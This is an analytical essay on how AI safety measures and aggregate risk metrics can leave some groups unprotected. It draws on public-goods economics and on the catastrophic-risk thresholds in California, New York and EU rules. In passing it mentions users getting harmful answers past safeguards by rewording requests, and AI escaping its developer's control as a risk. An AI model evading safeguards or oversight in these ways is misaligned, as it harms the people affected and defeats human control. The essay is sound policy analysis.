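# Who AI safety measures protect, and whether falling total risk hides unequal protection

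## How can total AI risk fall while some people stay unprotected?

AI safety is the effort to keep artificial intelligence from causing harm. Much of it concerns frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. One of these is Claude Fable 5.2, which the American company Anthropic released in November 2026. It writes software, works on scientific problems and operates a computer by itself. Such abilities can also help a criminal break into a network or a novice make a biological weapon. Models sometimes cause harm even when the user means none, by giving false information or bad advice. A safety measure is anything that reduces the harm a model may cause, whether it works inside the model or outside it.

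Developers and governments usually judge safety measures by an aggregate risk metric, a single number for a whole population, such as expected deaths or an average failure rate. This number can fall even if some people are no safer than before, or are less safe. Protection is unequal when a safety measure lowers risk much more for some groups than for others.

### Safety measures and the risk they leave

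Developers can build safeguards into a model or the service that delivers it, or they can restrict who uses the model. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology allow the company to offer Claude Fable 5.2 to all users. Claude Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model, but only cyber-defenders and life scientists who pass Anthropic's vetting can use it, according to the product page, *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

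A developer also has to secure its model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine the model's answers. A thief who copied them could run the model privately and remove its safeguards. Developers typically guard their servers against criminal gangs and disloyal employees. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) noted that some developers had made no public commitment to securing weights, and that data centres might not withstand the best-equipped attackers.

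Outside testing is done by people who don't work for the developer. An independent auditor, for example, may get full access to a model before its release and search it for flaws. Defences in society work even if all the developer's safeguards have failed. Firms that make DNA to order, for example, can check each order for dangerous sequences. Bengio and colleagues class such defences under "resilience", together with stockpiles of vaccines and plans for restoring computers after an attack. They judge the present efforts "uneven and largely untested", and add that the right defence for a place depends on its geography, languages and wealth.

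None of these measures works every time, so developers layer them. Even then, users can still sometimes get a harmful answer out of a guarded model by rewording the request or breaking it into smaller steps. NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023), part of the US standards agency's guidance on AI, uses the international definition of residual risk, "risk remaining after risk treatment", and notes that this risk falls directly on users or on affected individuals and communities. A pensioner who loses her savings to an AI-written scam, for example, may never have used a chatbot. NIST also warns that methods of measuring risk can fail to account for differences between groups.

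### Two groups and one total

In an example with invented numbers, group A makes up 90% of a population and group B 10%. At first, both groups face 100 serious harms from AI a year for every 100,000 people. Safety measures then cut A's rate to 20. B's rate may (i) fall to 60, (ii) stay at 100 or (iii) rise to 120.

The overall rate is the average of the two groups' rates, weighted by group size: 0.9 times A's rate plus 0.1 times B's. In case (i), that gives 18 + 6 = 24.

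| | A's rate | B's rate | Overall rate | Fall in overall rate | B's share of remaining harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 100 | 100 | 100 | – | 10% |
| (i) B gains less | 20 | 60 | 24 | 76% | 25% |
| (ii) B gains nothing | 20 | 100 | 28 | 72% | 36% |
| (iii) B becomes less safe | 20 | 120 | 30 | 70% | 40% |

The three cases differ a great deal morally, but anyone who saw only the fall in the overall rate (76%, 72% or 70%) would probably call them about equally successful. In case (i), a member of B can complain only that others gained more. In case (ii), the effort has not reduced her risk at all. In case (iii), she is in more danger than if nobody had done anything.

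The overall rate ranks the cases correctly, but the gap between them is small because B makes up only a tenth of the people counted. B's rate would have to climb past 820, more than eight times its starting level, before the overall rate rose at all. In practice, the gap between 24 and 30 might be too small to detect, since systematic data on the frequency and severity of AI harms remain limited for most risks, as Bengio and colleagues acknowledge.

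A different programme that lowered the rate to 30 in both groups would produce the same overall rate as case (iii). If it lowered the rate only to 31 in both groups, someone judging by the overall rate alone would have to prefer case (iii), even though that programme left B worse off than before. An inequality index, a single number for how uneven a distribution is, would differ between the two programmes.

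The weighting can also influence which group a developer protects first. Suppose that lowering either group's rate by one point costs the same, as it might if the work consisted of adapting a safeguard to each group's language. Lowering A's rate by a point then reduces the total nine times as much as lowering B's by a point. A developer trying to reduce the total on a fixed budget will therefore work on A first and may never get to B, even if it wishes B no harm.

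The total still matters. In a population of a million, case (iii) means 720 fewer serious harms a year in group A and 20 more in group B, a net reduction of 700. That is a large benefit, and a critic who looked only at group B would miss it.

### Where protection becomes unequal

Gaps like the one between A and B can arise from which harms are counted, how well a safeguard works for different people, who receives defensive tools, and who can absorb the remaining harm.

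Total risk includes only the harms that someone has decided to count. Bengio and colleagues limited their 2026 review to risks that arise at the frontier of AI capability and left out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, all of which the 2025 edition had covered. They were open about this choice, which they made to complement the work of other bodies that study those subjects. Political decisions can also change which harms count. In July 2025 the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change from its *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023). If members of B suffered another 50 harms a year of some uncounted kind, the overall rate in the example would still be 24, 28 or 30.

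A safeguard may then work well for A and badly for B. The plainest reason is that AI models perform worse in languages that are scarce in their training data. A safeguard can also cause harm itself. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) cites earlier studies in which filters and training meant to suppress toxic language harmed some users, especially speakers of African American English. This resembles case (iii), in which a measure intended to make a service safer makes it worse for a minority.

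Access to defensive AI tools can be unequal. A bank that passes a developer's vetting can use a model such as Mythos to find holes in its software before attackers do, while a small clinic outside the programme cannot. The clinic may even face more attacks if attackers turn from the bank to easier targets, a process known as risk displacement. But the clinic benefits if the bank finds a flaw in software they both use and the maker repairs it for everyone.

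The ability to absorb harm matters even where the rates are equal. If the same attack shuts down two hospitals, one might restore its systems from offline backups within a day, while the other, which has no backups, turns patients away for a month. A tally of attacks would count both hospitals the same. There is little evidence on how prepared different places are. Bengio and colleagues cite a World Economic Forum survey of 409 people in 57 countries. Respondents' confidence that critical infrastructure could cope with a cyberattack varied widely by region, but confidence is only a rough guide to preparedness.

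The four points need different fixes. Translating a safeguard better does not address a harm that nobody counts, and listing more harms does not pay for a hospital's backups.

### Where the question came from

The question "whose safety?" came out of a dispute between two groups of researchers. One group studies catastrophic risk, such as engineered pandemics or AI that escapes human control, and mostly calls its field AI safety. The other studies harm AI already causes, for instance through discrimination or surveillance, and mostly calls its field AI ethics.

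Official documents came to reflect both views. *Contesting AI Safety* (Wang, 2024) compares a 2022 White House blueprint, which dealt with discrimination and bias under the heading of safe systems, with a 2024 California bill, which mainly concerned mass casualties and very large financial losses. A model that satisfied either document might fail the other. In a speech timed to coincide with the British government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, US Vice-President Kamala Harris spoke of a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with explicit deepfake photographs, and asked, "is that not existential for her?" Wang reads the remark as a way of asking "safety for whom?" Harris wanted policy to cover "the full spectrum of AI risk", from threats to humanity as a whole to threats to individuals and communities (quoted in Chen, 2023, *The Siren Song of “AI Safety”*).

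Seth Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, and Alondra Nelson, a former acting head of the White House science office, had raised the question that same year in "AI Safety on Whose Terms?", published in the journal *Science*. According to Lazar's *Advocating for Sociotechnical AI Safety with Alondra Nelson in Science*, they opposed a narrowly technical approach and called for research that treats AI's risks as part of the wider social systems around the technology. Two weeks after the British summit, Lazar helped bring researchers from the two camps together at a meeting in California, which Stanford HAI's *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety* (2024) describes.

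Many researchers of catastrophic risk thought the question irrelevant. Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, said in 2023 that after extinction "all these other issues cease to even matter", a remark that Silva quotes to criticise. Tegmark's argument fits extinction well, because extinction would kill everyone in both A and B. Preventing it therefore protects both groups, which makes prevention look like a public good. The argument fits less well when a harm affects one hospital or one language community at a time.

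Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, describe the main criticism of each field. Critics of safety research say that focusing on improbable disasters draws money, talent and attention away from harms that marginalised people suffer now. Critics of ethics research reply that a demand for "justice" or "inclusivity" often gives engineers nothing definite to build. Roytburg and Miller sorted 6,442 conference papers by keyword and traced co-authorship between the two fields. About 83% of collaborations stayed within one field. But by the same keywords, about half of the authors in the network worked on both subjects, so the fields seem to be divided more by who works together than by what they study.

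To study the divide, Silva used a language model to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences by topic. Safety papers grew from 0.5% of the total in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, when they overtook ethics papers for the first time. Only 11% of safety papers mentioned harm to people or social groups, against 78% of ethics papers. This contrast needs care because Silva defined ethics papers as research on harm to people and groups, which made a high figure for them almost certain. A safety paper that mentioned only catastrophic risk did not count as mentioning harm to people, and the classifier used only titles and abstracts. Just 28 of the 2,182 safety papers dealt mainly with biological risk, tests for dangerous capabilities, deception by AI models or methods of controlling them. Most were about how models work internally, how to attack them or how to train them to behave. On these figures, the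 research that conferences publish as "safety" seldom deals directly with either camp's main worry.

Several philosophers and computer scientists have since tried to broaden the meaning of "safety". *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) argues that the field should be understood to cover social harms, such as bias and loss of privacy, as well as catastrophic ones, and that safety researchers often profess this broad view while acting on a narrower one. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, reviewed 383 papers and found that the largest group was about keeping AI reliable when its data contain noise and errors, rather than about preventing extinction. Their search terms included "robust", which would have drawn in many papers of that kind. Their practical worry doesn't depend on this count. They warn that if the public equates safety with preventing extinction, people who doubt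 the forecasts of extinction may resist safety measures altogether. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, mapped 3,550 papers, about half from each camp, and proposed that the two camps work together on shared problems, such as opaque models and weak governance, without first settling their differences over values.

Defining safety more broadly would include more of group B's harms in the total, but it would not by itself lower B's rate of harm. Everyone already counts cyberattacks as a safety risk, yet a developer can still give group A the best tools against them and leave B no better protected than before.

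## Is AI safety a public good that protects everyone equally?

Whether safety measures can leave group B behind depends partly on what kind of good protection is. Economists classify goods by two properties. A good is rival if one person's use leaves less of it for others, and excludable if its supplier can keep people from using it. A loaf of bread is both. The two properties yield four kinds of good, for which Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025), in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, give international examples:

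| | Rival | Non-rival |
|---|---|---|
| Excludable | Private good: an oil reserve | Club good: a satellite network |
| Non-excludable | Common good: fish in the ocean | Public good: a stable climate |

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods*, the definition of a public good has little to do with whether the state or someone else supplies it, and the boundaries depend on technology, values and tastes. *Advancing the concept of public goods* (Kaul and Mendoza, 2003) gives the example of television. Anyone with a set could watch any channel until broadcasters learned to scramble their signals and charge a fee. Some channels then became club goods, although one person's viewing still took nothing from anyone else's. An AI company makes a similar choice when it decides whether to publish a safety method or keep it for its customers.

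People who will receive a good anyway have little reason to pay for it, a problem known as free riding. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) applies this to AI companies. Each company benefits when its competitors tighten their security, because the industry then has fewer weak points, but each would rather not pay to tighten its own. If they all reason this way, the industry spends too little on security.

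### The case for a global public good

Blomquist, Siegel and their fourteen co-authors argue that markets will supply too little AI safety because developers pay its full cost and capture only part of the benefit. AI's risks cross borders, so a developer that makes its models safer also protects people in countries that contributed nothing, and it cannot charge them for it. A company may keep a new way of making models reliable to itself, but researchers tend to publish early and share code, so others usually learn the method eventually. This undersupply of safety gives governments a reason to fund it and to coordinate with one another.

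Blomquist and colleagues list "Safety protocols benefit all users equally" in one table as an example of non-rivalry. Another table also gives it as an example and attributes the idea to a statement that Chinese and Western scientists issued in Venice in September 2024. The passage they quote from that statement calls AI safety a global public good because the risks are global, and doesn't mention equal benefits. Non-rivalry doesn't imply equal benefits either. A hospital in Kenya can adopt a safety protocol without taking it away from a hospital in Canada, but the protocol may still do far more for the Canadian hospital, for instance if only that hospital has staff who can apply it.

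Blomquist and colleagues qualify the table entry in their main text, where they write that the tools and resources that produce safety "may themselves be excludable or rivalrous". Computing power, research money and specialists are both excludable and rivalrous. Governments may also keep safety tools from their rivals, because a method that helps engineers supervise a model can often help them make it more capable. Blomquist and colleagues also list the distribution of safety's benefits across regions among the questions that need research. Their claim is best read as applying to the outcome, a world in which AI is safe, and not to everything that helps bring it about.

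Blomquist and colleagues also worry, under the heading of "development equity", that safety rules might slow the use of AI against poverty or preserve old inequalities between countries. Developing countries had a similar fear about limits on carbon emissions, which the UN climate convention addressed with the principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities". Some people reply that safe AI will eventually make every economy so much richer that distribution will matter less. Blomquist and colleagues answer that developing countries cannot rely on this promise, because without a say now they could miss the early gains and be left out of later decisions.

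Restrictions on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, might burden some countries more than others. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) says these models spread the capacity to develop, evaluate and govern AI beyond a few powerful countries and laboratories. A ban on releasing them might protect a poorer country from misuse but also take away its best chance of running a strong model of its own.

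Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, applies the term "public good" to AI itself as well as to its safety. *Advanced AI as a Global Public Good and a Global Risk* (Bengio, 2025) argues that transformative AI creates three kinds of catastrophic risk: destructive chaos caused by weak actors, concentration of power among strong ones, and loss of control to rogue AIs. Bengio wants the world to manage such AI as a global public good. An advanced model does not meet the economists' definition of a public good, since its owner can deny anyone access, but Bengio is making a point about governance. In slides from the same year, he wrote that market forces and national competition alone cannot manage artificial general intelligence.

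His three risks also differ in whom they threaten. A rogue AI could endanger everyone, but a concentration of power benefits some people, and a small group of attackers can choose its victims.

### How separate efforts combine

Protection usually depends on many people's efforts and on how those efforts combine. The economist Jack Hirshleifer compared three rules for combining them. In the formulas below, xᵢ is the effort of contributor i and X is the resulting level of protection. The example supposes that three developers make efforts of 2, 7 and 9.

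| Rule | Formula | Efforts 2, 7, 9 | Lowest rises by 3 | Highest rises by 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | X = x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ | 18 | 21 | 21 |
| Weakest link | X = min(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| Best shot | X = max(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) | 9 | 9 | 12 |

Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* applies the same rules to computer security and illustrates them with a city under attack. The city's protection may depend on the builders' combined work on the wall, on the wall's lowest point if the enemy can climb over there, or on the highest wall if the city has several, one behind another. Barrett's *Why Cooperate?* (2007) sorts global public goods in much the same way, into "aggregate efforts", "weakest links" and "single best efforts".

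Blomquist and colleagues illustrate the sum rule with joint work on standards for assessing AI safety. The search for flaws in widely used software may be a clearer example, since the repairs add up. In Varian's model, the party with the most to gain relative to its costs does all the work and the others ride free. This free riding, which economists usually treat as a problem, can help the poor here by giving them protection they could not have bought. But whoever does the work also decides where to look, and a bank will search the software that banks use.

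Guarding dangerous models is closer to a weakest-link problem, because if several developers hold equally dangerous models, a thief only needs to steal a model from the one with the worst security. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the thief would not face the legal and commercial pressures that restrain a company. No theft of this kind had been publicly confirmed as of December 2025.

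A developer can also create the weak link on purpose by releasing a model's weights, which it cannot take back. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) gives an example from August 2025. OpenAI found that its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below one of its leading closed models on a test of practical know-how relevant to biological weapons. For that kind of know-how, restricting access to the closed model would have added little protection once the open model was released.

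Under the weakest-link rule, everyone gets the same level of protection, but the least careful contributor sets it. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, showed that underprovision is milder under this rule than under the sum rule, and worse under best shot. If the least careful contributor does less, it lowers its own protection along with everyone else's, whereas under best shot each party can wait for another to succeed. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, found the same pattern of free riding in experiments.

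This good news depends on the contributors being alike. Let P(x) be the probability that a system holds when everyone makes effort x, and suppose each person values a working system at 1. Extra effort is worth making as long as P′(x), the gain in probability from a little more of it, exceeds its cost. Varian shows that voluntary effort stops where P′(x) equals the highest cost in the group, while the best level for the group is where P′(x) equals the average cost. If all costs are the same, the two levels coincide. If effort costs one member much more than the rest, everyone gets too little protection.

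A poor country that cannot afford to guard its laboratories can therefore make rich countries less safe, which gives rich countries a selfish reason to help. *Book Review* (Anomaly, 2009), a review of Barrett's book, argues more generally that weakest-link goods give each nation a reason to contribute to the development and stability of all the others.

In real cases, protection often depends on more than the weakest contributor. A burglar who fails at the worst-guarded developer may try the next, so the other developers' guards also matter. Hirshleifer (1985), in a correction to his earlier article, described such intermediate cases by ranking the efforts from smallest to largest and giving each a weight. With weights of 1, 0.5 and 0.2, efforts of 2, 7 and 9 would yield a protection level of 2 + 3.5 + 1.8 = 7.3. Each unit of effort from the weakest contributor still adds the most protection.

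As an example of a best-shot good, Blomquist and colleagues suggest a breakthrough in formal verification, which is mathematical proof that a program does what its designers specified. One team's success could serve the whole world, but how much it helps a particular group depends on the problem the team chose to solve. In a chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006), Barrett cites an estimate that in 2000 only 10% of global research funds went to the 90% of the disease burden that affects the world's poorest people.

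Research meant for the rich can also help the poor. Barrett notes that an American charity funded the polio vaccines with Americans in mind, but the vaccines later became the main tools of a worldwide eradication campaign. If an AI laboratory learned to prevent its own models from being deceptive and shared the method, users everywhere would benefit. But the laboratory would have less reason to work on a fault that appeared only in a language few of its customers speak.

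### From "nobody is excluded" to "everybody benefits equally"

Varian's model also shows why equal access need not mean equal benefit. Person i's expected payoff is P(X) × vᵢ − cᵢxᵢ, where P(X) is the probability that the system works, vᵢ is what a working system is worth to that person, and cᵢxᵢ is the cost of that person's effort. If nobody can be shut out, P(X) is the same for everyone, but the values and costs can still differ.

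Suppose, with invented numbers, that a safety rule raises P, the probability that a system works, from 0.5 to 0.9 and costs everyone 5 to obey. If a working system is worth 100 to a member of group A, she gains 0.4 × 100 − 5 = 35. If it is worth only 10 to a member of group B, she gets 0.4 × 10 − 5 = −1, so the rule leaves her worse off even though nobody has excluded her from its protection. If the member of B had no backups or savings and a working system were worth 200 to her, she would gain 75, more than twice as much as the member of A.

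Kaul and Mendoza make the same distinction without algebra. They distinguish publicness in consumption, which means that a good is available to everyone, from publicness in the distribution of its benefits. Financial stability is one of their examples. A central bank may have to hold costly reserves to maintain it, and although everyone lives with the result, poor people probably gain less from it than rich people do. Kaul and Mendoza add a third dimension, publicness in decisions, which is whether the people a good affects have a say in which goods to provide, how much of them, and in what form. They draw the three dimensions as a "triangle of publicness", which one can use to check how far a good falls short on each.

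In *How to Improve the Provision of Global Public Goods*, a chapter of the same volume, Kaul, Conceição and colleagues state that the definition of a public good does not require decisions about it to be public or its benefits to be shared equitably. It therefore doesn't follow that a good benefits everybody equally because nobody is excluded from it, and finding out who gained requires looking at the particular good.

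Some global public goods have helped developing countries most, and others have helped rich countries most. Barrett reports an estimate that eradicating smallpox was worth about $1.35 billion a year, in 1967 dollars. At least $1 billion of this went to developing countries, where the disease was still killing people. Rich countries had long been free of it and mainly saved the cost of vaccination. Protecting the ozone layer did more for rich countries, partly because the layer was thinning most near the poles and people with white skin were at greater risk. Developing countries had other priorities, and in 1990 the parties to the ozone treaty agreed to cover their extra costs so that joining would not leave them worse off.

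Kaul, Conceição and colleagues describe a model by the economist Agnar Sandmo that explains why such payments can be necessary. In the model, a rich and a poor country both want a global public good, and the poor country can produce it more cheaply. It is then efficient for the poor country to produce more of the good, but doing so reduces its consumption, which is already low. Without a transfer from the rich country, the poor country may end up worse off. The same could happen if the most efficient way to make AI safer were for poorer countries to give up uses of AI that they badly needed.

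Even free goods can have barriers to access. Kaul and Mendoza note that someone who cannot read gets little from the world's written knowledge, and they call goods with such barriers "only partly public". A published test for dangerous flaws in AI models may be of little use to a health ministry without engineers.

The public often has little say in decisions about public goods. In AI, a few companies and governments make most of the choices on which everyone's safety depends. The preface to *Cross-Cutting Issues* summarises research by Heather Baser, who found that most developing countries lacked the capacity to take part in negotiations over global public goods or to carry out what was agreed. They were "more takers than makers of the global agenda". Having a say in these decisions is especially important because, as Kaul observes, people may have to live with a public good whether they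 like it or not. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) proposes a system centred on the United Nations, with stronger rights to information, expression and participation. The proposal would not by itself give group B better protection, but B could at least object to a plan that ignored it.

People may also disagree about whether something is a benefit. Barrett called the protection of human rights a global public good, and Anomaly objected that some people actively oppose particular rights. For Anomaly, the public goods framework is appealing because it deals with outcomes that everyone can recognise as beneficial, whatever their moral commitments. Avoiding extinction fits that description better than limits on what a chatbot may discuss.

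### Which safety measures can leave people out

Safety measures range from those that protect everyone to those that a supplier can sell to one customer at a time.

| Safety measure | Can the supplier leave people out? | Kind of good |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing extinction | No | Public good |
| Preventing the theft of a dangerous model | Hardly | Close to a public good |
| Publishing safety research | No, but some people cannot use it | Public good with access barriers |
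| Safeguards on a company's AI service | Yes for users, no for bystanders | Part club good, part public good |
| Early access to a defensive model | Yes | Club good |
| A security engineer's time | Yes | Private good |

Preventing extinction is the clearest case of safety that protects everyone equally, because extinction would spare no one. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) simply assumes that existential risks from advanced AI are non-excludable. Preventing the theft of a model comes close to protecting everyone equally, but who benefits depends on how the thief would use it. A thief who uses it to design a contagious pathogen threatens people everywhere, while one who uses it for fraud will probably target people with poor defences, who therefore gain most from the developer's security.

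An AI service's refusal to help with a biological weapon protects even people who have never used the service, while its safeguards against dangerous medical advice protect only the people who ask it for advice. The company decides who can use the service, and therefore who can get this second kind of protection.

Early access to a defensive model, as in Anthropic's Project Glasswing, is a club good. One member's use hardly reduces what is available to the others, at least while there is enough computing power, but the company chooses the members.

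Withholding a model from the public is harder to classify, because it is meant to protect everyone but also keeps a tool from defenders. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) sets out a framework that measures the delay separately for each actor. The value of giving defenders a head start depends partly on whether attackers can use a substitute and how many defenders get early access. If attackers can easily find another model and a small clinic cannot, withholding may delay the clinic more than the people who threaten it.

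### Prevention for people who cannot afford defences

Defenders of the public-good view can accept all this and still argue that preventing threats at the source is the best protection poor people are likely to get. Kaul and Mendoza observe that people who can afford it respond to crime by putting more locks on their doors. The streets remain dangerous for everyone else. When prevention fails, safety depends on what each person can buy. A villager with no security software and no early access to a vaccine has more to gain than a rich city-dweller if nobody builds the cyberweapon or the pathogen.

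Barrett treats defence against bioterrorism as a weakest-link good, because a pathogen released in one country can spread to all the others. Each country gets only a fraction of the benefit of its own prevention and cannot rely on other countries to do their part. Countries are therefore likely to spend too little on preventing an attack and more on limiting the damage at home, for instance by stockpiling vaccines, which protects the countries that can afford it. Moving money from stockpiles to prevention would make protection both greater and more equal. The eradication of smallpox shows that the poor can gain most when a threat is removed altogether.

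Rich countries and rival companies also have self-interested reasons to pay for prevention. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) argues that no country or organisation benefits from AI incidents, because they would harm everyone, and that competitors should share some safety knowledge, as Boeing and Airbus do. The claim that everyone would be harmed is roughly right for a pandemic but too strong for a fraud.

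This is a good argument for prevention over private defence, but it does not show that every programme of prevention is equally good for the poor. Poor people could still pay more for prevention than it is worth to them, as in the safety rule example, unless others covered part of their costs. They also benefit only if developers try to prevent the harms that threaten them, and developers have to decide which harms to look for before they can stop any at the source.

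## Which harms do official risk thresholds count, and whose do they miss?

Legislators have begun to make part of that decision for the most advanced models. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier AI. The European Union has its own rules. The American laws define the harms they cover with a threshold, a level of harm high enough to count as a catastrophe. They usually don't require developers to assess harms below it.

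### Thresholds in law

California's SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, has been in force since January 2026. Under the definition in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a copy of the enacted text, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage to property. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model did at least one of these things:

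- gave expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- acted without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it
- escaped the control of its developer or user

The law applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The state can fine them up to $1 million for each violation.

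The wording on cyberattacks probably covers only those a model carries out without human supervision. If a model broke into a chain of hospitals by itself and 60 patients died, the incident would qualify, but it probably would not if a criminal gang had supervised the model throughout, however many patients died. Help with a biological weapon counts whether or not humans are in charge.

New York's RAISE Act of December 2025 first defined critical harm as at least 100 deaths or $1 billion in damages, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). An amendment then replaced this definition with California's, almost word for word, according to the text in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. The governor signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January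 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect on the same day with a "virtually identical" definition, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

California's threshold also changed. A draft of SB 53 analysed by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection set it at more than 100 people, and the law as passed lowered it to more than 50. An incident that killed 80 people would be a catastrophe under the law but not under that draft. The science of AI gives no basis for choosing either number, so the choice is political.

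Both states also require developers to report some smaller harms, such as an injury to one person when a developer loses control of a model. The report must include the date, a short description and the reason the incident qualifies, but it need not identify the people or places harmed. The reports are exempt from public records laws, so the public will see only yearly summaries of "anonymized and aggregated information", starting in 2027 in California and 2028 in New York. These summaries could show that incidents were becoming rarer without showing who was still being harmed.

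The EU's AI Act defines a systemic risk as one with a significant impact on the EU market, because of a model's reach or its effects on health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The EU's approach sets no threshold in deaths or dollars. A code of practice explains how developers can meet their duties on systemic risks. The experts who chaired the drafting of its safety chapter call the code a "voluntary tool", but the duties are binding. The European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can restrict a model's access to the market and fine its developer up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The EU's AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

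Under the code, developers must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that developers must also identify other systemic risks to public health, safety and fundamental rights. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) also lists societal well-being and gives harm to democratic processes as an example. Discrimination could therefore count in Europe as a threat to fundamental rights. But it is not one of the four mandatory risks, so whether it is assessed depends largely on whether a developer decides that its model poses a systemic risk of this kind.

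The laws also differ in where the victims may live. SB 53 does not require the 50 people to be Californians, so deaths in Nigeria count as much as deaths in California. The EU's definition requires an impact on the EU market, so a harm confined to Nigeria might not meet it.

### Thresholds that developers choose

SB 53 lets each large developer set its own capability thresholds in its frontier safety framework, the published rules on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them. The state can fine a developer for breaking its own framework, so the thresholds it chooses have some legal force.

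OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 defined severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of May 2025 and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 based thresholds on what a model can do. One of Anthropic's thresholds was the ability to significantly help a person with a basic technical background make and use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. One of Google DeepMind's was the ability to change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings in ways that could lead to severe harm on a large scale.

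| Document | What counts | Number of people | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, New York RAISE Act as amended | Harm from one incident of a listed kind | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion in property |
| EU code of practice | Four named risks, and others the developer identifies | None | None |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Severe harm from tracked capabilities | Thousands killed or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions in economic damage |
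| Anthropic, May 2025 | Dangerous capabilities | None | None |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Dangerous capabilities, including manipulation | None | None |

An incident that killed 500 people would count as a catastrophe under California law but would not have met OpenAI's definition of severe harm. OpenAI's framework reserved its strictest procedures for the worst cases, and the company had other policies for ordinary misuse, so the definition does not mean that OpenAI thought 500 deaths acceptable.

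Silva and her co-author Serena Oduro observe that most developers' frameworks have no trigger for discrimination. Under those frameworks, a model that served Black users much worse than others in decisions about housing or jobs would not set off any safeguards. They name two exceptions. NVIDIA's framework covers "unlawful discrimination at scale", which leads to a mandatory review by an independent ethics committee. Cohere's covers harm from ordinary use without malicious intent, including discriminatory outcomes. These examples show that a developer can cover discrimination and weapons in the same document, but not that it treats them equally, since a committee review may end with no change to the model.

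### What each unit counts

A threshold measured in deaths gives every life the same weight. Fifty-one deaths in a refugee camp count as much as 51 in a wealthy suburb, which is a merit. But the threshold doesn't distinguish between deaths spread randomly across the population and deaths that all occur in one minority. It can also miss the loss of an entire small community. An incident that killed all 50 inhabitants of a village, and nobody else, would fall one death short of California's threshold.

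The requirement that deaths come from a single incident matters as much as the number of deaths required. Suppose a model's bad medical advice kills one person a week. After a year, 52 people are dead, but each died in a separate incident. Slow or scattered harm can therefore grow very large without legally counting as a catastrophic risk. These 52 deaths would not count even if they had all happened on the same day, because giving bad advice is not one of the listed kinds of conduct.

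A threshold set in dollars gives more weight to places with expensive property. Suppose a model attacks a power grid by itself and the attack starts fires. The damage reaches $1 billion after about 2,900 homes burn down if each is worth $350,000, but only after 100,000 burn down if each is worth $10,000. Fires that left 90,000 families homeless in the poorer place would do $900 million in damage, so they would not meet the threshold unless they also killed or seriously injured more than 50 people.

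Likewise, a model that stole $2 million from each of 600 companies would exceed the threshold, taking $1.2 billion in total, but one that emptied the accounts of five million people with $100 each would fall below it, taking $500 million, even though many of the victims might have lost all their savings.

Dollar thresholds give less weight to harm in poor places, but SB 53 and the RAISE Act limit this bias by also counting deaths. Disasters in poor places often kill many people, and those deaths count whatever the buildings were worth. Both laws also exclude falls in the value of shares, whose owners are richer than average. Without that exclusion, a stock market drop could count as a catastrophe. Distributional weights could correct the remaining bias by counting a dollar lost by a poor person more than a dollar lost by a rich one, but neither law uses them.

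OpenAI's threshold for severe harm, which is hundreds of billions of dollars in damage or thousands of people killed or gravely injured, shows the same bias on a larger scale. Rwanda, a country of about 14 million people, produces roughly $14 billion a year. An attack that wiped out a full year of that output would count as severe harm only if it also killed or gravely injured thousands of people.

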